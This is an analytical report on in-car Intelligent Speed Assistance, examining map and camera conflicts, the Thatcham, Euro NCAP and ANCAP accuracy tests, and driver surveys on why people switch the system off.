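At a slip road, the map and the camera can agree on the wrong limit. *Joint interpretation of on-board vision and static GPS cartography* (Bargeton, Moutarde and colleagues, 2010) describes a prototype designed for this situation. For example, the main road may have a limit of 80 km/h and the exit lane a limit of 50, with an arrow below the 50 sign telling drivers that it applies only to the exit.

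| Driver's route | Map | Camera | A car that shows the latest sign | The prototype | Legal limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on the main road | 80 | 50, from the exit sign | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Takes the exit | 80 | 50, then 80 from the main road's sign | 80 | 50 | 50 |

A driver who stays on the main road sees the arrow and ignores the 50 sign, but a car that overlooks the arrow gives a false warning. A driver who takes the exit can see that the 80 sign on the left belongs to the main road. But the map still places the car on the main road and the camera reads the 80 sign, so both sources give 80. Any method that only weighs the two sources against each other will choose 80, and the driver will get no warning at 70.

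Bargeton and colleagues solved this by adding a detector that uses lane markings to tell when the car changes lanes. The prototype ignores a limit for the exit lane unless the car then moves into that lane. Once the car is there, the prototype accepts only lower limits, so it rejects the 80. If its current reading becomes too old, it uses the map's limit, but only where no nearby road has a different one. This condition would not help at the roadworks, where the map identifies the road correctly but has the wrong limit for it.

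The prototype handled several typical situations correctly on the road, but Bargeton and colleagues had not yet tested it on longer drives. It detected only about 80 per cent of the extra signs that show a limit applies to an exit. When it misses one, it applies the exit's 50 limit to all traffic.

Errors like these may not affect a car's result in the EU accuracy test. The testers leave out signs that are ambiguous about which lane they apply to, but the manufacturer can ask for correct readings at such places to count, even though wrong ones do not. This rewards a system that does better than the rule demands, but it means difficult junctions can raise a car's score and never lower it.

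### What the driver is told

The Commission requires the car to indicate when it has no perceived speed limit because a sign is hidden, missing or ambiguous. The car may also display an assumed limit, but only with a prominent question mark beside it. In Hyundai's *Intelligent Speed Limit Assist operation*, the display shows three dashes when the car cannot recognise the limit. The car does not have to warn a driver who exceeds an assumed limit, because it must warn only when the perceived speed limit is known.

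The car therefore shows the question mark when information is missing, but not when the map and the camera conflict. Once the software chooses between them, the car has a perceived speed limit and can display it without qualification. The driver sees the same plain 50 at the start of the roadworks, when it is right, and a week later, when it is wrong. Lauffenburger and colleagues' system calculated a conflict of 0.855 on a scale from 0 to 1 before choosing 110, but the EU rule would not require a car to show the driver that conflict.

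Carmakers could display a question mark whenever the map and the camera disagree. It would alert the driver to the old roadworks sign. But it would also appear at the start of most real roadworks, and might encourage drivers to doubt a correct limit where people are working on the road. It would not appear on the slip road, because the two sources agree there.

Drivers' trust should better match the display's accuracy if they check the signs when it shows a question mark and rely on it when it doesn't. This works only if most wrong limits carry a question mark. Otherwise, drivers may come to trust unmarked limits too much. Hyundai warns owners that the system may not work properly even when no warning message appears.

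There is only indirect evidence that showing uncertainty would improve trust in ISA. Lees and Lee's experiment on collision warnings suggests that drivers may forgive an error they can understand, but it varied the type of alarm, not whether the display showed uncertainty. A direct test would show drivers the same wrong limits with and without a question mark beside them, and record both how much they said they trusted the car and how often they checked the signs. More trust would not be an improvement if it made drivers check less when the car was wrong.

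A specific message may be more useful than a question mark. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) requires a car that cannot tell whether the condition for a conditional limit holds, such as rain, to show the normal limit and indicate that a conditional one exists. Mercedes-Benz displays the additional sign itself in such cases. Drivers who see a limit marked "when wet" know to look at the road surface, but they cannot tell from a question mark what is in doubt.

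### Where the map gets its limits

Maps would disagree with signs less often if map makers learnt of new limits sooner. HERE, which sells map updates and so has an interest in a high figure, estimates that 10 per cent of speed limits change each year. If that figure is right, changes are spread evenly over the year and each update is perfect, a map updated once a year, the minimum under the EU rule, would have about 5 per cent of its limits out of date on average. With quarterly updates, the figure would be a little over 1 per cent. The camera would correct some of these errors by reading the new signs.

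Euro NCAP gives a car 2 of the 20 points for speed assistance if the car receives speed limits continuously while driving, and 1 point if it receives wireless updates at least every three months.

Road authorities decide most speed limits, so their records could reach map makers before anyone has photographed the new sign. According to CROW, a Dutch knowledge centre for transport and infrastructure, EU rules on traffic information require authorities to make their existing speed limit data available for reuse from 2025, but this does not help where an authority has no digital record. The Dutch government told the lower house of parliament in a letter that industry must also pass speed limits on to road users from 2025, provided the data are good enough.

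Official data can be wrong too. According to the Norwegian fact sheet, even an updated map may contain errors from the data its maker received. Researchers at the Norwegian institute SINTEF checked the quality of speed limit data for ISA in a pilot around Oslo in October 2021, and *ISA datakvalitet, oppsummering* (Moen and Arnesen, 2022) reports a number of discrepancies. When maps share an official source, one correction can reach all of them, but until it does, cars of different makes may all have the same wrong limit.

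Live data would help most at roadworks, because neither the camera nor the map can show whether a temporary limit still applies or the sign was left behind. Euro NCAP now gives points to cars that send and receive warnings of construction zones, through a shared data service or directly between vehicles. Such a warning could show that the roadworks are still active, even if it does not include the temporary limit. Someone would still have to cancel the warning when the crew leaves, or it would be as misleading as an old sign.

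## The Thatcham Research road test: accuracy by distance and by speed limit change

In June 2026 Thatcham Research published a road test of ISA in three new cars. It measured distance-based accuracy, which the EU rule uses, and event-based accuracy, the share of speed limit changes after which the displayed limit is correct. The worst car displayed the correct limit for just over 90% of the distance, enough to meet the EU's legal minimum, but was wrong after about a quarter of the changes.

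### Three cars over 4,500 miles

Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* reports that Thatcham's team spent more than three weeks driving an MG ZS, a BMW i5 and a Tesla Model Y on many kinds of road. They covered just over 4,500 miles (about 7,200 km). Whenever the legal limit changed, they recorded whether the car displayed the new one.

The team disregarded delays of up to two seconds, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. The EU rule gives a car the same time to display a new sign. In two seconds, a car travels about 27 metres at 30 mph and 63 metres at 70 mph.

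| Car | Distance-based accuracy (%) | Event-based accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3 | 74.3 |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98 | 82.6 |
| BMW i5 | 98.39 | 90.3 |

The MG's display was wrong for 8.7 per cent of the distance. The one-in-four error rate applies only to the places where the speed limit changed.

The BMW did best on both measures, but Yousif Al-Ani, a senior driver assistance engineer at Thatcham, told Auto Express that its errors were often much larger than the Tesla's, which were usually 10 mph too high or too low. The Tesla had trouble in the countryside, where its map was poorer, and with LED signs.

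A 10 mph error in reading the limit matters more in town than on a motorway, because the EU's delay before the warning sound depends on the percentage by which the car exceeds the limit it has read. A driver doing a legal 30 mph may hear the warning after three seconds if the car reads the limit as 20, while one doing a steady 70 has at least five seconds before it sounds if the car reads 60.

*Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports that all three cars displayed limits that are not legal in the UK, including several instances of 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. A driver can tell that these are wrong without seeing a sign. A displayed limit of 5 mph sets off a warning at almost any speed, and a displayed limit of 100 mph prevents warnings at the speeds most people drive. Thatcham also warns that a car whose cruise control follows the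 perceived limit could brake or accelerate harshly in response to such an error.

### How one missed change becomes a kilometre

A hypothetical 100 km drive with 35 speed limit changes helps to explain the gap between the two scores. If the cars performed as they did for Thatcham, and every stretch where a car had the wrong limit began at a change it had misread, the errors would look like this.

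| Car | Misread changes | Distance with the wrong limit | Average length of each error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 9.0 | 8.7 km | 1.0 km |
| Tesla Model Y | 6.1 | Just over 2 km | 0.3 km |
| BMW i5 | 3.4 | 1.6 km | 0.5 km |

The MG makes about nine errors, and the BMW three or four. The MG also takes about twice as long as the BMW to correct each error, so it travels more than five times as far with the wrong speed limit. The Tesla makes more errors than the BMW but corrects them sooner.

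More generally, let S be the average distance between changes of limit and L the average length of a wrong stretch. Then

1 − distance-based accuracy = (1 − event-based accuracy) × L / S.

The ratio L/S follows from Thatcham's scores alone and is about a third for the MG, a sixth for the BMW and an eighth for the Tesla. The lengths in kilometres also depend on the number of speed limit changes, which is invented. With only 10 changes in 100 km, as might happen on a trip mostly by motorway, the MG's errors would average 3.4 km.

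The formula also shows that accuracy by distance will be higher than accuracy by speed limit change whenever errors last, on average, for less than the distance between changes. Nearly any system that eventually corrects itself should therefore have a gap between the two scores.

A car can also start showing the wrong limit in the middle of a road where the limit has not changed, for instance by reading the sign on a service road, so the assumption that every wrong stretch begins at a misread change is too simple. Such an error lowers distance-based accuracy, but Thatcham's event score would not count it if the display was correct again before the next change. With these errors included, the MG would have made more than nine mistakes on the invented drive, and its mistakes at changes would have lasted less than a kilometre on average.

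Some of the failed changes may have been late rather than wrong. A car that displays the new limit three seconds late fails that change, although at 30 mph it has shown the old limit for only 40 metres. If three of the MG's nine errors were this short, the other six would average about 1.4 km in length.

An event score therefore treats a delay of a few seconds the same as an error that lasts for miles. A distance score gives little weight to short errors, even where they matter. Many limits drop at small villages, and an error that lasts a kilometre can cover a driver's whole trip through the village. At 30 mph, that is 75 seconds with the wrong limit, but over a long motorway trip the same kilometre barely affects the distance score.

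Neither score separates displayed limits that are too high from those that are too low, and the EU test doesn't either. A car that misses a change usually keeps showing the old limit, which can cause a missed warning after the limit falls and a false one after it rises. On a round trip by the same road, the limit rises as often as it falls. If a car missed rises and falls equally often, about half of its errors would show a limit that was too low.

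### What a careful driver hears

Drivers notice warnings more than accuracy percentages, and the share of warnings that are false depends on the driver as well as the car, as in the earlier example based on driving time. If misreadings cause 10 false warnings over some period, half of all warnings are false for a driver who exceeds the limit 10 times, and 10 in 11 are false for a driver who exceeds it once.

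Based on Thatcham's event scores, and assuming 35 speed limit changes per 100 km, the MG would give 10 false warnings in about 220 km. The next table assumes that half of the errors show a limit that is too low, and that each of these triggers one false warning. It also includes the 99 per cent accuracy that ETSC had wanted for signs with numbers.

| Event-based accuracy | False warnings in 220 km | False share if the driver speeds 10 times | False share if the driver speeds once |
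|---|---|---|---|
| 74.3% (MG ZS) | 9.9 | 50% | 91% |
| 82.6% (Tesla Model Y) | 6.7 | 40% | 87% |
| 90.3% (BMW i5) | 3.7 | 27% | 79% |
| 99% (ETSC's proposal) | 0.4 | 4% | 28% |

The same BMW's warnings would seem fairly reliable to one driver and nearly useless to another. Event-based accuracy would have to exceed 97 per cent for most of the careful driver's warnings to be true. Al-Ani suggested 90 per cent as a minimum for approval and said manufacturers should aim higher. On these assumptions, a car that just met the minimum would give the careful driver about four false warnings for every true one.

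These are rough figures. The system would correct some misreadings before the sound began, and others would happen in traffic too slow to trigger a warning. But the difference between the two drivers would remain, since it comes from how often they speed.

Careful drivers therefore see the system at its worst. They also lose the least by switching it off, because it would seldom have warned them correctly. They do lose help with the occasional lapse, such as failing to notice a 30 sign after an hour on faster roads.

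A careful driver can also judge ISA by its display. If they glance at the MG's dashboard now and then, they will see the correct limit about nine times in ten, which gives a much better impression of the system than the warnings do.

### How much weight the test can bear

The differences between the cars are probably too large to be due to chance. If each car drove a third of the distance and met 35 speed limit changes per 100 km, it would have met about 840 changes. The margin of error would then be roughly 3 percentage points for the MG and 2 for the BMW, far less than the 16 points between them. The true margins would be wider if the cars passed the same difficult junctions repeatedly, because those results would not be independent. If the cars took different routes, the roads could also explain part of the difference.

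The results are hard to generalise because they come from three cars in one country. According to Autocar, Thatcham says the cars' systems represent 10 per cent of those in new cars. The other 90 per cent might be better or worse. British roads also have their own signs and limits, and the maps these systems use may be less accurate in other countries.

Thatcham is a non-profit research centre funded by insurers, as CollisionWeek notes. It is campaigning for a new approval test and plans to use its assessments in a vehicle risk rating for insurers, so it has some interest in showing that the current test overlooks important failures. The insurers themselves have no obvious reason to want ISA to look bad, because they pay for crashes and gain if it works.

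All three cars passed the EU's distance threshold on Thatcham's own drive, the MG narrowly. Some press coverage suggests otherwise, and Autocar reported in its headline that the technology fails. The cars did badly on accuracy at changes of speed limit, which the legal standard does not measure. The result is good evidence that the standard allows many errors at these changes, but it does not indicate that the cars do worse than their approval tests implied.

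Thatcham's conclusions about drivers go well beyond its data. "This is exactly why people are turning the speed-limit assist off," Al-Ani told Auto Express. Many people do turn it off, including 46 per cent of drivers in a survey reported in Which?'s *Is technology ruining new cars?*, but Thatcham measured what the cars displayed, not whether drivers switched the system off. Thatcham also called the MG's 74.3 per cent accuracy too low for most drivers to trust, and considered even the BMW's 90.3 per cent not good enough for widespread acceptance. Both judgements are plausible, but the road test did not establish how accurate a system must be before people leave it on. To find out, researchers would need to give similar drivers systems of differing accuracy and record what they did.

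### Euro NCAP's 2,000 km assessment

Since January 2026 Euro NCAP has used both measures in its ratings. Its old test of speed assistance covered only about 100 km and was apparently too coarse to show a difference between the MG and the BMW. Autocar reports that Euro NCAP had rated the speed assistance in both cars as "adequate", although it rated the i5 together with the rest of the 5 Series. Euro NCAP had used the same words to describe the hybrid MG ZS and the i5, noting that each combined a map with live camera readings to handle fixed, variable and temporary limits.

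The route now runs for at least 2,000 km through three to five countries. Each country must account for at least a fifth of the distance, and at least a tenth of the total must be driven at night. What Car?'s *2026 car safety update* reports that Euro NCAP picks the countries at random from nine, so that manufacturers cannot tune their systems for one or two of them. The drive should take about five days. One camera records the dashboard and another records the road ahead, while satellite positioning locates the car to within 2 cm.

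Euro NCAP defines an event more broadly than Thatcham does, counting changes in the displayed limit as well as changes in the legal limit. A new limit counts as correct only if it appears within two seconds before or after the legal change, or within 10 metres of it if the car is travelling at 20 km/h or less. A car that displays 80 km/h well before the end of a 50 km/h zone therefore fails the event.

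Counting changes in the displayed limit catches mid-road errors that Thatcham's method can miss. Suppose a car on an 80 km/h road reads the 50 sign on a slip road, displays 50, and then returns to 80. Thatcham would have nothing to record because the legal limit has not changed. Under Euro NCAP's definition, the drop to 50 is an error. On a literal reading, the return to 80 is also an error, because the legal limit did not change then either.

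The event score is more generous about which limits count. It covers only the types that the manufacturer claims the system can handle, whereas the distance score covers every type. A manufacturer whose cars cannot handle wet-weather limits can leave them out of the claim, and errors on those limits will then lower only the distance score.

A car gets 2 points if its distance-based accuracy is above 80 per cent. The requirement for the other 2 points appears in the protocol as "> 80 -10%", which seems to mean an event-based accuracy above 70 per cent. If so, all three of Thatcham's cars, including the MG that Thatcham considers unacceptable, would have earned full points for accuracy if they had scored the same on Euro NCAP's route. Al-Ani's proposed minimum of 90 per cent would have excluded both the MG and the Tesla.

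The distance score is easy to pass because most of the route is on fast roads. In each country, highways make up at least 60 per cent of the route and urban roads between 5 and 10 per cent. A car that showed the wrong limit on all urban roads and the right one everywhere else would still be right for at least 90 per cent of the distance. The EU rule is stricter on this point because it requires 80 per cent on urban roads alone. Euro NCAP's event score would also penalise this car more heavily than the distance score does, because limits change more often in and around towns.

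Accuracy is also worth only 4 of the 20 points for speed assistance, while adaptive cruise control that sets the car's speed based on the perceived limit can earn 8. Manufacturers can therefore gain more points by having the car act on the limit than by getting the limit right. Accuracy could still matter more than its points suggest, because according to What Car? a car needs 80 per cent, with a 10 per cent tolerance, to get the top five-star rating.

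### Early results from the new test

Before the official tests began, Euro NCAP demonstrated the method to journalists on a 35-mile drive with five cars. The Volvo EX90 correctly identified 76 per cent of limit changes and showed the right limit for 80 per cent of the drive, which gave it an overall score of 78 per cent. The Mazda CX-80 showed the right limit for 98 per cent of the distance and scored 87 per cent overall. If the overall score is the average of the two accuracy figures, as the Volvo's results suggest, the Mazda also identified about 76 per cent of the changes.

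The two cars would then have misread changes equally often, yet the Volvo showed the wrong limit for ten times as much of the distance. Its errors must have lasted much longer, or started in the middle of a road. Euro NCAP told What Car? that such a short drive does not represent how any of the cars perform. The drive is still a good illustration of why a test needs both scores.

The Kia EV3 did best in the demonstration, with an accuracy of 87 per cent for speed limit changes and 92 per cent overall. Adriano Palao, who leads Euro NCAP's work on the test, hopes that accurate limits will stop people switching the system off as soon as they get in the car. He added that Euro NCAP cannot change the warning sounds, which EU law requires and he does not think are beneficial.

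Euro NCAP published the first official ratings on 8 July 2026, giving five stars to both the BMW iX3 and the Zeekr 7GT (*A new benchmark for vehicle safety*, 2026). According to BMW Group (2026), the iX3 displayed the correct limit on 97 per cent of a route of about 2,000 km through Italy, France, Germany and Austria. This is the distance score, which is higher than the score for speed limit changes for nearly every car.

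The iX3 did less well in a similar test by ANCAP, which rates cars for Australia and New Zealand. On local metropolitan and regional roads, it recognised the limit in 73 per cent of test events and for 92 per cent of the distance, according to Driven Car Guide's *BMW iX3 earns five stars under ANCAP's new 2026 tests*. Its error rate by distance was more than twice as high as in Europe. The signs and maps were different from those in Europe, but so was the mix of roads, as Euro NCAP's route is mostly highway.

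The iX3's results in Australia are close to the MG's in Britain, even though the iX3 is newer, more expensive and received five stars from both programmes. The results also confirm that the gap Thatcham found is not unique to its method or to British roads.

Most buyers will see only the star rating, which is a poor guide to how well a car reads speed limits. *Euro NCAP 2026* (Hesse, 2026) reports that Euro NCAP rated ten more cars in November. Nine got five stars and the Nissan Leaf got four. The stars also cover crash protection, collision avoidance and what happens after a crash, so the Leaf's lower rating does not mean that it misreads more signs, and the other nine may differ widely in how often they give false warnings.

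### Other tests in late 2026

In November, Gibson also tested speed assistance and driver monitoring in seven popular cars for Auto Express (*Why's my car beeping and bonging at me?*, 2026). Jaecoo and Leapmotor came last, and Tesla also drew criticism, according to the Israeli news site וואלה's *הסינים וטסלה בתחתית* (2026). That ranking covers driver assistance as a whole, so a car that reads every speed limit sign correctly could still come last because it repeatedly alerts drivers to watch the road.

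A Belgian test gives more specific evidence about wrong limits, though not about ISA itself. In July the road safety group Johanna.be spent three days testing Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which drives the car while a human driver watches. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026) reported the results in September. The cars covered about 400 km, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *特斯拉FSD在欧洲引发质疑* (2026). The system exceeded the limit on most of the 30 km/h stretches tested around Brussels, averaging 44 km/h.

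The screen showed that the car had recognised the 30 signs, but it still often gave the limit as 50. Johanna.be compared this to a passenger who keeps assuring the driver that the limit is 50. An ISA system using that limit would fail to warn a driver going 44 km/h on the kind of street where people walk and cycle.

Johanna.be campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists and looked closely at streets with low limits, so its findings do not give an error rate for Belgian roads in general. They also do not contradict the Tesla's score of nearly 98 per cent in Britain. If 30 km/h streets made up 2 km of a 100 km drive, a car could display 50 km/h on all of them and still be right for 98 per cent of the distance.

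## What drivers switched off after the mandate

Thatcham blamed misread speed limits for drivers switching ISA off, but its road test measured only how the cars performed. The figure most often cited for drivers comes from a survey of 1,561 UK car owners that Deltapoll carried out for Which? on 10–13 January 2025. Among those with speed assistance, 46 per cent switched it off at least some of the time. This was the highest share for the five driver aids in the survey, ahead of lane-keeping assistance (42 per cent), automatic emergency braking (34), drowsiness monitoring (32) and blind-spot monitoring (30).

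Deltapoll weighted the answers to represent UK adults, so the sample is better than most. But the 46 per cent also covers cars not built to the EU rule, because the survey took place six months after the EU deadline, when many owners would still have had older cars. Which? describes speed assistance as a feature that alerts drivers who go too fast or automatically limits the car's speed. Some owners may have taken that to include an older kind of limiter that the driver sets by hand. They would have good reason to leave such a limiter off most of the time.

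### Wrong, or just not wanted?

Most people who had switched off speed assistance told Which? that they didn't need it. In the same survey, half of those who had turned off lane-keeping assistance called it dangerous, annoying or distracting. This difference counts against Thatcham's explanation, because if wrong limits were the main reason for switching off speed assistance, more of its users would probably have made similar complaints.

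"I don't need it" can mean several things, though. Some drivers read the signs and rarely speed. Some want to speed without being reminded, and may not want to tell a pollster that. Others may have decided that a system they have to check against the signs is no more useful than the signs alone. Careful drivers are especially likely to think this, since they get few correct warnings to make up for the false ones. For them, inaccuracy could be the reason the system seems unnecessary.

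One complaint to Which? shows how hard it is to separate drivers' reasons for switching systems off. A 75-year-old woman said her Hyundai i20 constantly misread speed limits, such as showing 80 mph in a 30 mph zone. That error would have kept ISA silent, so she knew the car was wrong from the number on the display. The lane-keeping system terrified her because it turned the wheel as she steered around parked cars. She had thought about buying an old car with none of this technology. A driver who has lost patience with one system may well switch off the others too.

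Vehicle logs could help distinguish these explanations if they recorded when drivers switched ISA off, along with the car's speed, the speed limit the system detected and the legal limit. If drivers switch ISA off because of its errors, they should do so soon after false warnings, and more often in cars that misread more signs. Drivers who resent correct warnings would switch it off after those instead. Drivers who see no need for ISA would switch it off about as often in cars that misread few signs as in cars that misread many.

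To estimate how much of the switching off is due to errors, a manufacturer could take one model and give half the cars, chosen at random, more accurate software six months before the rest. Comparing two makes would not be enough, because an MG and a BMW attract different buyers and may have different warning sounds. Suppose owners in both groups had been switching ISA off on 30 per cent of trips. If the figure fell to 20 per cent with the new software and stayed at 30 without it, errors would account for at least a third of the switching off. The share could be higher, because the new software would still make some mistakes and some owners might never notice the improvement.

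In a trial with test cars, researchers could also replace the sound with a silent flashing sign for half the drivers in each group. If those drivers left ISA on despite seeing just as many wrong limits, it would be the sound that made the errors intolerable. Manufacturers could then encourage drivers to leave ISA on by making the warning less irritating as well as by improving the readings.

### What the later surveys asked

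Several later surveys have covered driver aids as a group. In March 2026, ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* described a survey of lorry drivers for the German Road Safety Council (DVR). In August, Carscoops' *One In Five Drivers Switches Off The Safety Tech* reported on a poll that the research company Censuswide ran for Dick Lovett, a British car dealership group. The international motoring federation FIA's regional body for Europe, the Middle East and Africa commissioned the engineering company MdynamiX and Kempten University to survey motoring club members. The market research firm Uscale ran its own study, which its managing director, Axel Sprenger, discussed with Iggulden in *SPEAKER INTERVIEW* (2026).

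The last column of the table gives any separate result for speed assistance in these accounts.

| Survey | Respondents | Main result | Speed assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which? | 1,561 UK car owners | 54% switch off at least one of five aids at least sometimes | 46% of users switch it off at least sometimes |
| DVR | More than 500 lorry drivers | 59% switch off aids at least sometimes | 16%, but see below |
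| Dick Lovett | 1,350 UK motorists | 21.3% disable automatic emergency braking | None |
| FIA | More than 13,500 motoring club members | About a third turn off lane-keeping assistance | None |
| Uscale | About 4,000 drivers of cars up to three years old | Drivers often do not use the aids at all | None |

The DVR's 16 per cent and Which?'s 46 per cent probably measure different things. ETSC describes the DVR figure as the share of drivers who turn ISA off, while Trans.info's *More than half of truck drivers disable driver assistance systems* describes it as the share who do not use ISA regularly. Neither description fits the results well. The figures for the five systems were 56 per cent for lane-keeping assistance, 16 for ISA, 15 for adaptive cruise control, 8 for turning assistance and 5 for emergency braking, which add up to exactly 100. That would be an odd coincidence if drivers could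 name several systems, so it is more likely that each driver named the one they switched off most often. If so, the share who ever switch off ISA could be well above 16 per cent.

Many of the lorries may also have had no ISA to switch off, since it became compulsory on all new lorries only in July 2024.

The UADS Institute's survey is more useful on drivers' reasons. According to Trans.info, nearly 80 per cent of the drivers considered driver aids useful, yet about 53 per cent felt bothered or distracted by warnings, interventions or false alarms. Just under 37 per cent tended not to trust the aids or did not trust them at all. These questions covered all the aids together, so the complaints may be mainly about lane-keeping.

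ETSC attributes the lack of acceptance to a "training vacuum". About 32 per cent of the drivers had received no training in the systems, and another 45 per cent had learnt about them informally from colleagues. Training could well help, particularly for the 12 per cent who did not know which systems their lorry had. But these figures do not show that trained drivers switch the systems off less, and a driver who understands why the lorry has misread a sign may still want to stop the noise.

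Autohaus' *Allianz Umfrage* reported in October 2024 that half of lorry drivers surveyed by the insurer Allianz switched off assistance systems. This is close to the DVR's later figure of 59 per cent, and both figures cover driver aids in general.

The figures also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Carscoops reports that nearly 18 per cent of drivers in the Dick Lovett survey avoided lane-keeping assistance, compared with 42 per cent in the Which? survey who switched it off at least sometimes. For emergency braking the figures were 21 and 34 per cent. Which? also counted people who only occasionally switched a system off, which is a simpler explanation for the gap than drivers growing more tolerant in the 18 months between the surveys.

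The FIA survey suggests that drivers object more to help they have not asked for. Sixty-nine per cent used adaptive cruise control frequently or always, whereas about a third turned lane-keeping assistance off and nearly another third did not use it. Drivers normally turn on cruise control when they want it, while lane-keeping may steer against them without warning. ISA is more like lane-keeping in this respect, because it comes on by itself every time the car starts. Cruise control and lane-keeping also differ in reliability, so the survey cannot show which difference matters more.

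The Uscale study comes closest to covering the right cars, because all its participants drove cars no more than three years old. Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo's *ADAS Satisfaction Study 2025* (2026) reports a sample of 4,025. Uscale recruited half of them through social media and half from a representative online panel. Sprenger told Iggulden that the social media group tended to be more critical, so a combined figure would probably overstate dissatisfaction among all drivers. Uscale sells the detailed results for each system and brand to subscribers.

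Auto Bild's *Assistenzsysteme im Auto* reports that only 35 per cent of drivers in one study were "very satisfied" with their driver aids, and that false alarms reduce acceptance. This partly supports Thatcham's view. But satisfaction is a poor measure of use, because drivers may leave on a system they merely tolerate.

### From "sometimes" to a share of driving

In the Which? survey, 46 per cent is the share of drivers who ever switch ISA off, not the share of driving done without it. Someone who switched it off once on holiday counts the same as someone who does it every morning. Let q be the share of drivers who ever switch ISA off, and d the share of those drivers' distance that they cover with it off. If these drivers drive as far as everyone else, the share of all driving done without ISA is q × d. The table shows how widely this can vary when q is 46 per cent.

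| How often these drivers switch ISA off | Share of all driving without ISA |
|---|---|
| One trip in 50 | 0.9% |
| One trip in 5 | 9.2% |
| Every second trip | 23% |
| Every trip | 46% |

The DVR survey gives a rough idea of where in this range the true figure may lie. Nineteen per cent of its lorry drivers switched aids off frequently and 40 per cent occasionally. If the ratio were the same among Which?'s speed assistance users, about 15 per cent of them would switch it off frequently and 31 per cent occasionally. If "frequently" means 80 per cent of a driver's distance and "occasionally" means 5 per cent, ISA would be off for about 13 per cent of all driving, and the frequent group would account for nearly nine-tenths of that.

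Car owners may not split into the same groups as lorry drivers, and the figures of 80 and 5 per cent are guesses. But on almost any reasonable guess, a minority of drivers would do most of the driving without ISA. Their reasons for giving up on the system would therefore matter much more than other drivers' reasons for occasionally switching it off.

Surveys may also count drivers as having switched ISA off when they have only silenced the warning and kept the flashing sign, since they could reasonably say that they switch speed assistance off. These drivers still get some help, so it would be wrong to count the distance they drive as distance without ISA.

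The British trials showed that the share of the safety benefit lost depends on whether drivers switch ISA off when they want to speed, so even an exact figure for the distance driven with ISA off would not be enough to calculate it.

### How switching off becomes a routine

People form habits by repeating an action in the same situation, especially if it brings a quick reward. ISA comes back on whenever the car starts, so drivers face the same situation every day, and the reward for switching it off is a quiet drive.

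Switching ISA off could become a habit. A driver hears a false warning on the way to work and looks for the setting that turns it off. The next day the warning sounds at the same place, and the driver has to use the touchscreen in traffic again. Switching ISA off in the driveway is easier, so the driver starts doing that, and after a few weeks does it without thinking.

Thatcham's results suggest how quickly this could happen. Under the assumptions used earlier for its event scores, a car like the MG would give a false warning about every 22 km, and one like the BMW about every 60 km. On a 20 km commute, the MG's driver would hear one on most trips and the BMW's driver on about one trip in three. If switching ISA off takes a few seconds, the MG's driver has good reason to do it on every trip, while the BMW's driver may find it easier to put up with an occasional false warning.

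This routine defeats the purpose of the reset, because a driver who switches ISA off in the driveway will not notice if an update has removed the false warning. Accuracy in the first weeks of ownership may therefore matter more than accuracy two years later.

Not every driver will develop a habit of switching ISA off, and researchers could use logs to estimate how common the habit is. A driver who has it would switch ISA off at the start of nearly every trip, on any road, while one reacting to errors would often do so in the same places.

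### How carmakers and Euro NCAP have responded

Hyundai's reply to the complaint about the i20 dealt mainly with what the owner could do. The company told Which? that drivers may need time to get used to the systems, and recommended adjusting the settings to their own taste. It added that the law requires the systems, and that drivers can deactivate them each time they start the car. Hyundai also said that it tests its cars on real roads and, where possible, provides software improvements to address customers' concerns. An owner can change when and how a car warns, but no setting corrects a car that reads a 30 limit as 80. Telling drivers they can deactivate the systems at each start could also encourage them to do so routinely, in which case they would not benefit from later improvements.

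Michael Passingham, a car expert at Which?, drove 11 cars in three months, one of which warned him that he was 50 mph over the limit. He could see why so many people switch the system off, but says he learnt fairly quickly what each car's weaknesses were and where to pay extra attention. He thinks even a mistaken system makes people drive more consciously. That may be true of someone who tests cars for a living, but a driver who hears a false warning on the same road every day is at least as likely to start ignoring it.

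The DVR puts more of the responsibility on manufacturers than Hyundai does in its reply. DVR president Manfred Wirsch told ETSC that manufacturers could increase acceptance with clearer warnings, fewer false alarms, and standard symbols and labels. Standard symbols would help drivers who move between vehicles, as many lorry drivers do, but would not make the readings more accurate.

Euro NCAP has tried to change manufacturers' incentives for fitting these systems. Before 2026 it awarded points for some driver aids just for being fitted, and tested others under controlled conditions. Which? helped to found the programme in the 1990s and says Euro NCAP added real-world driving partly to stop manufacturers designing systems merely to pass the test. Euro NCAP also planned to take driver-friendliness into account.

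Ten months after the change, Euro NCAP's Matthew Avery was concerned that irritating systems put drivers off and was still promising to make driver assistance better (McNamara, 2026, *Annoying car safety tech is a big 'turn-off' that must be stopped*). New ratings can influence only the cars that manufacturers have yet to design or update. They also measure how a car performs with ISA on, so a manufacturer could score well even if most of its customers switch the system off.

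Some carmakers have adopted a speed limit that drivers cannot switch off. Rzeczpospolita's *Elektroniczny stróż prędkości. Żeby ratował życie, musi zdobyć zaufanie* (2026) reports that Volvo introduced a maximum of 180 km/h for its new cars in 2020, and that Renault announced a similar cap for Renault and Dacia models in 2021. Because such a cap does not depend on road signs, it cannot misread them, but it also does not stop a driver from doing 60 in a 50 zone. According to the newspaper, it matters mainly on German motorways without a speed limit.

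### What the manufacturers' figures would settle

The data that manufacturers must report under the EU rule could replace much of this guesswork. It is unclear whether the European Commission has published those figures or its assessment of ISA, which was due by the end of 2025.

The share of distance driven with ISA off would show where drivers fall between 0.9 and 46 per cent. If it were 5 per cent, most of the people who told Which? that they switched the system off would be doing so only occasionally. A share close to 40 per cent would suggest that many drivers switch it off routinely.

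The figures would also help test ETSC's prediction that drivers would switch off sounds more than other designs. If drivers covered about the same share of their distance with sounds off as with speed control off, the Commission's decision to allow sounds would look much better, at least with regard to switching off.

The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/... supplementing Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2021) allows ISA to turn itself off, without telling the driver, while an automated system such as automated lane keeping controls the car's speed. Anyone analysing the reports would need to exclude distance driven this way from the totals, or owners of the most automated cars would appear to reject ISA more often than they do.

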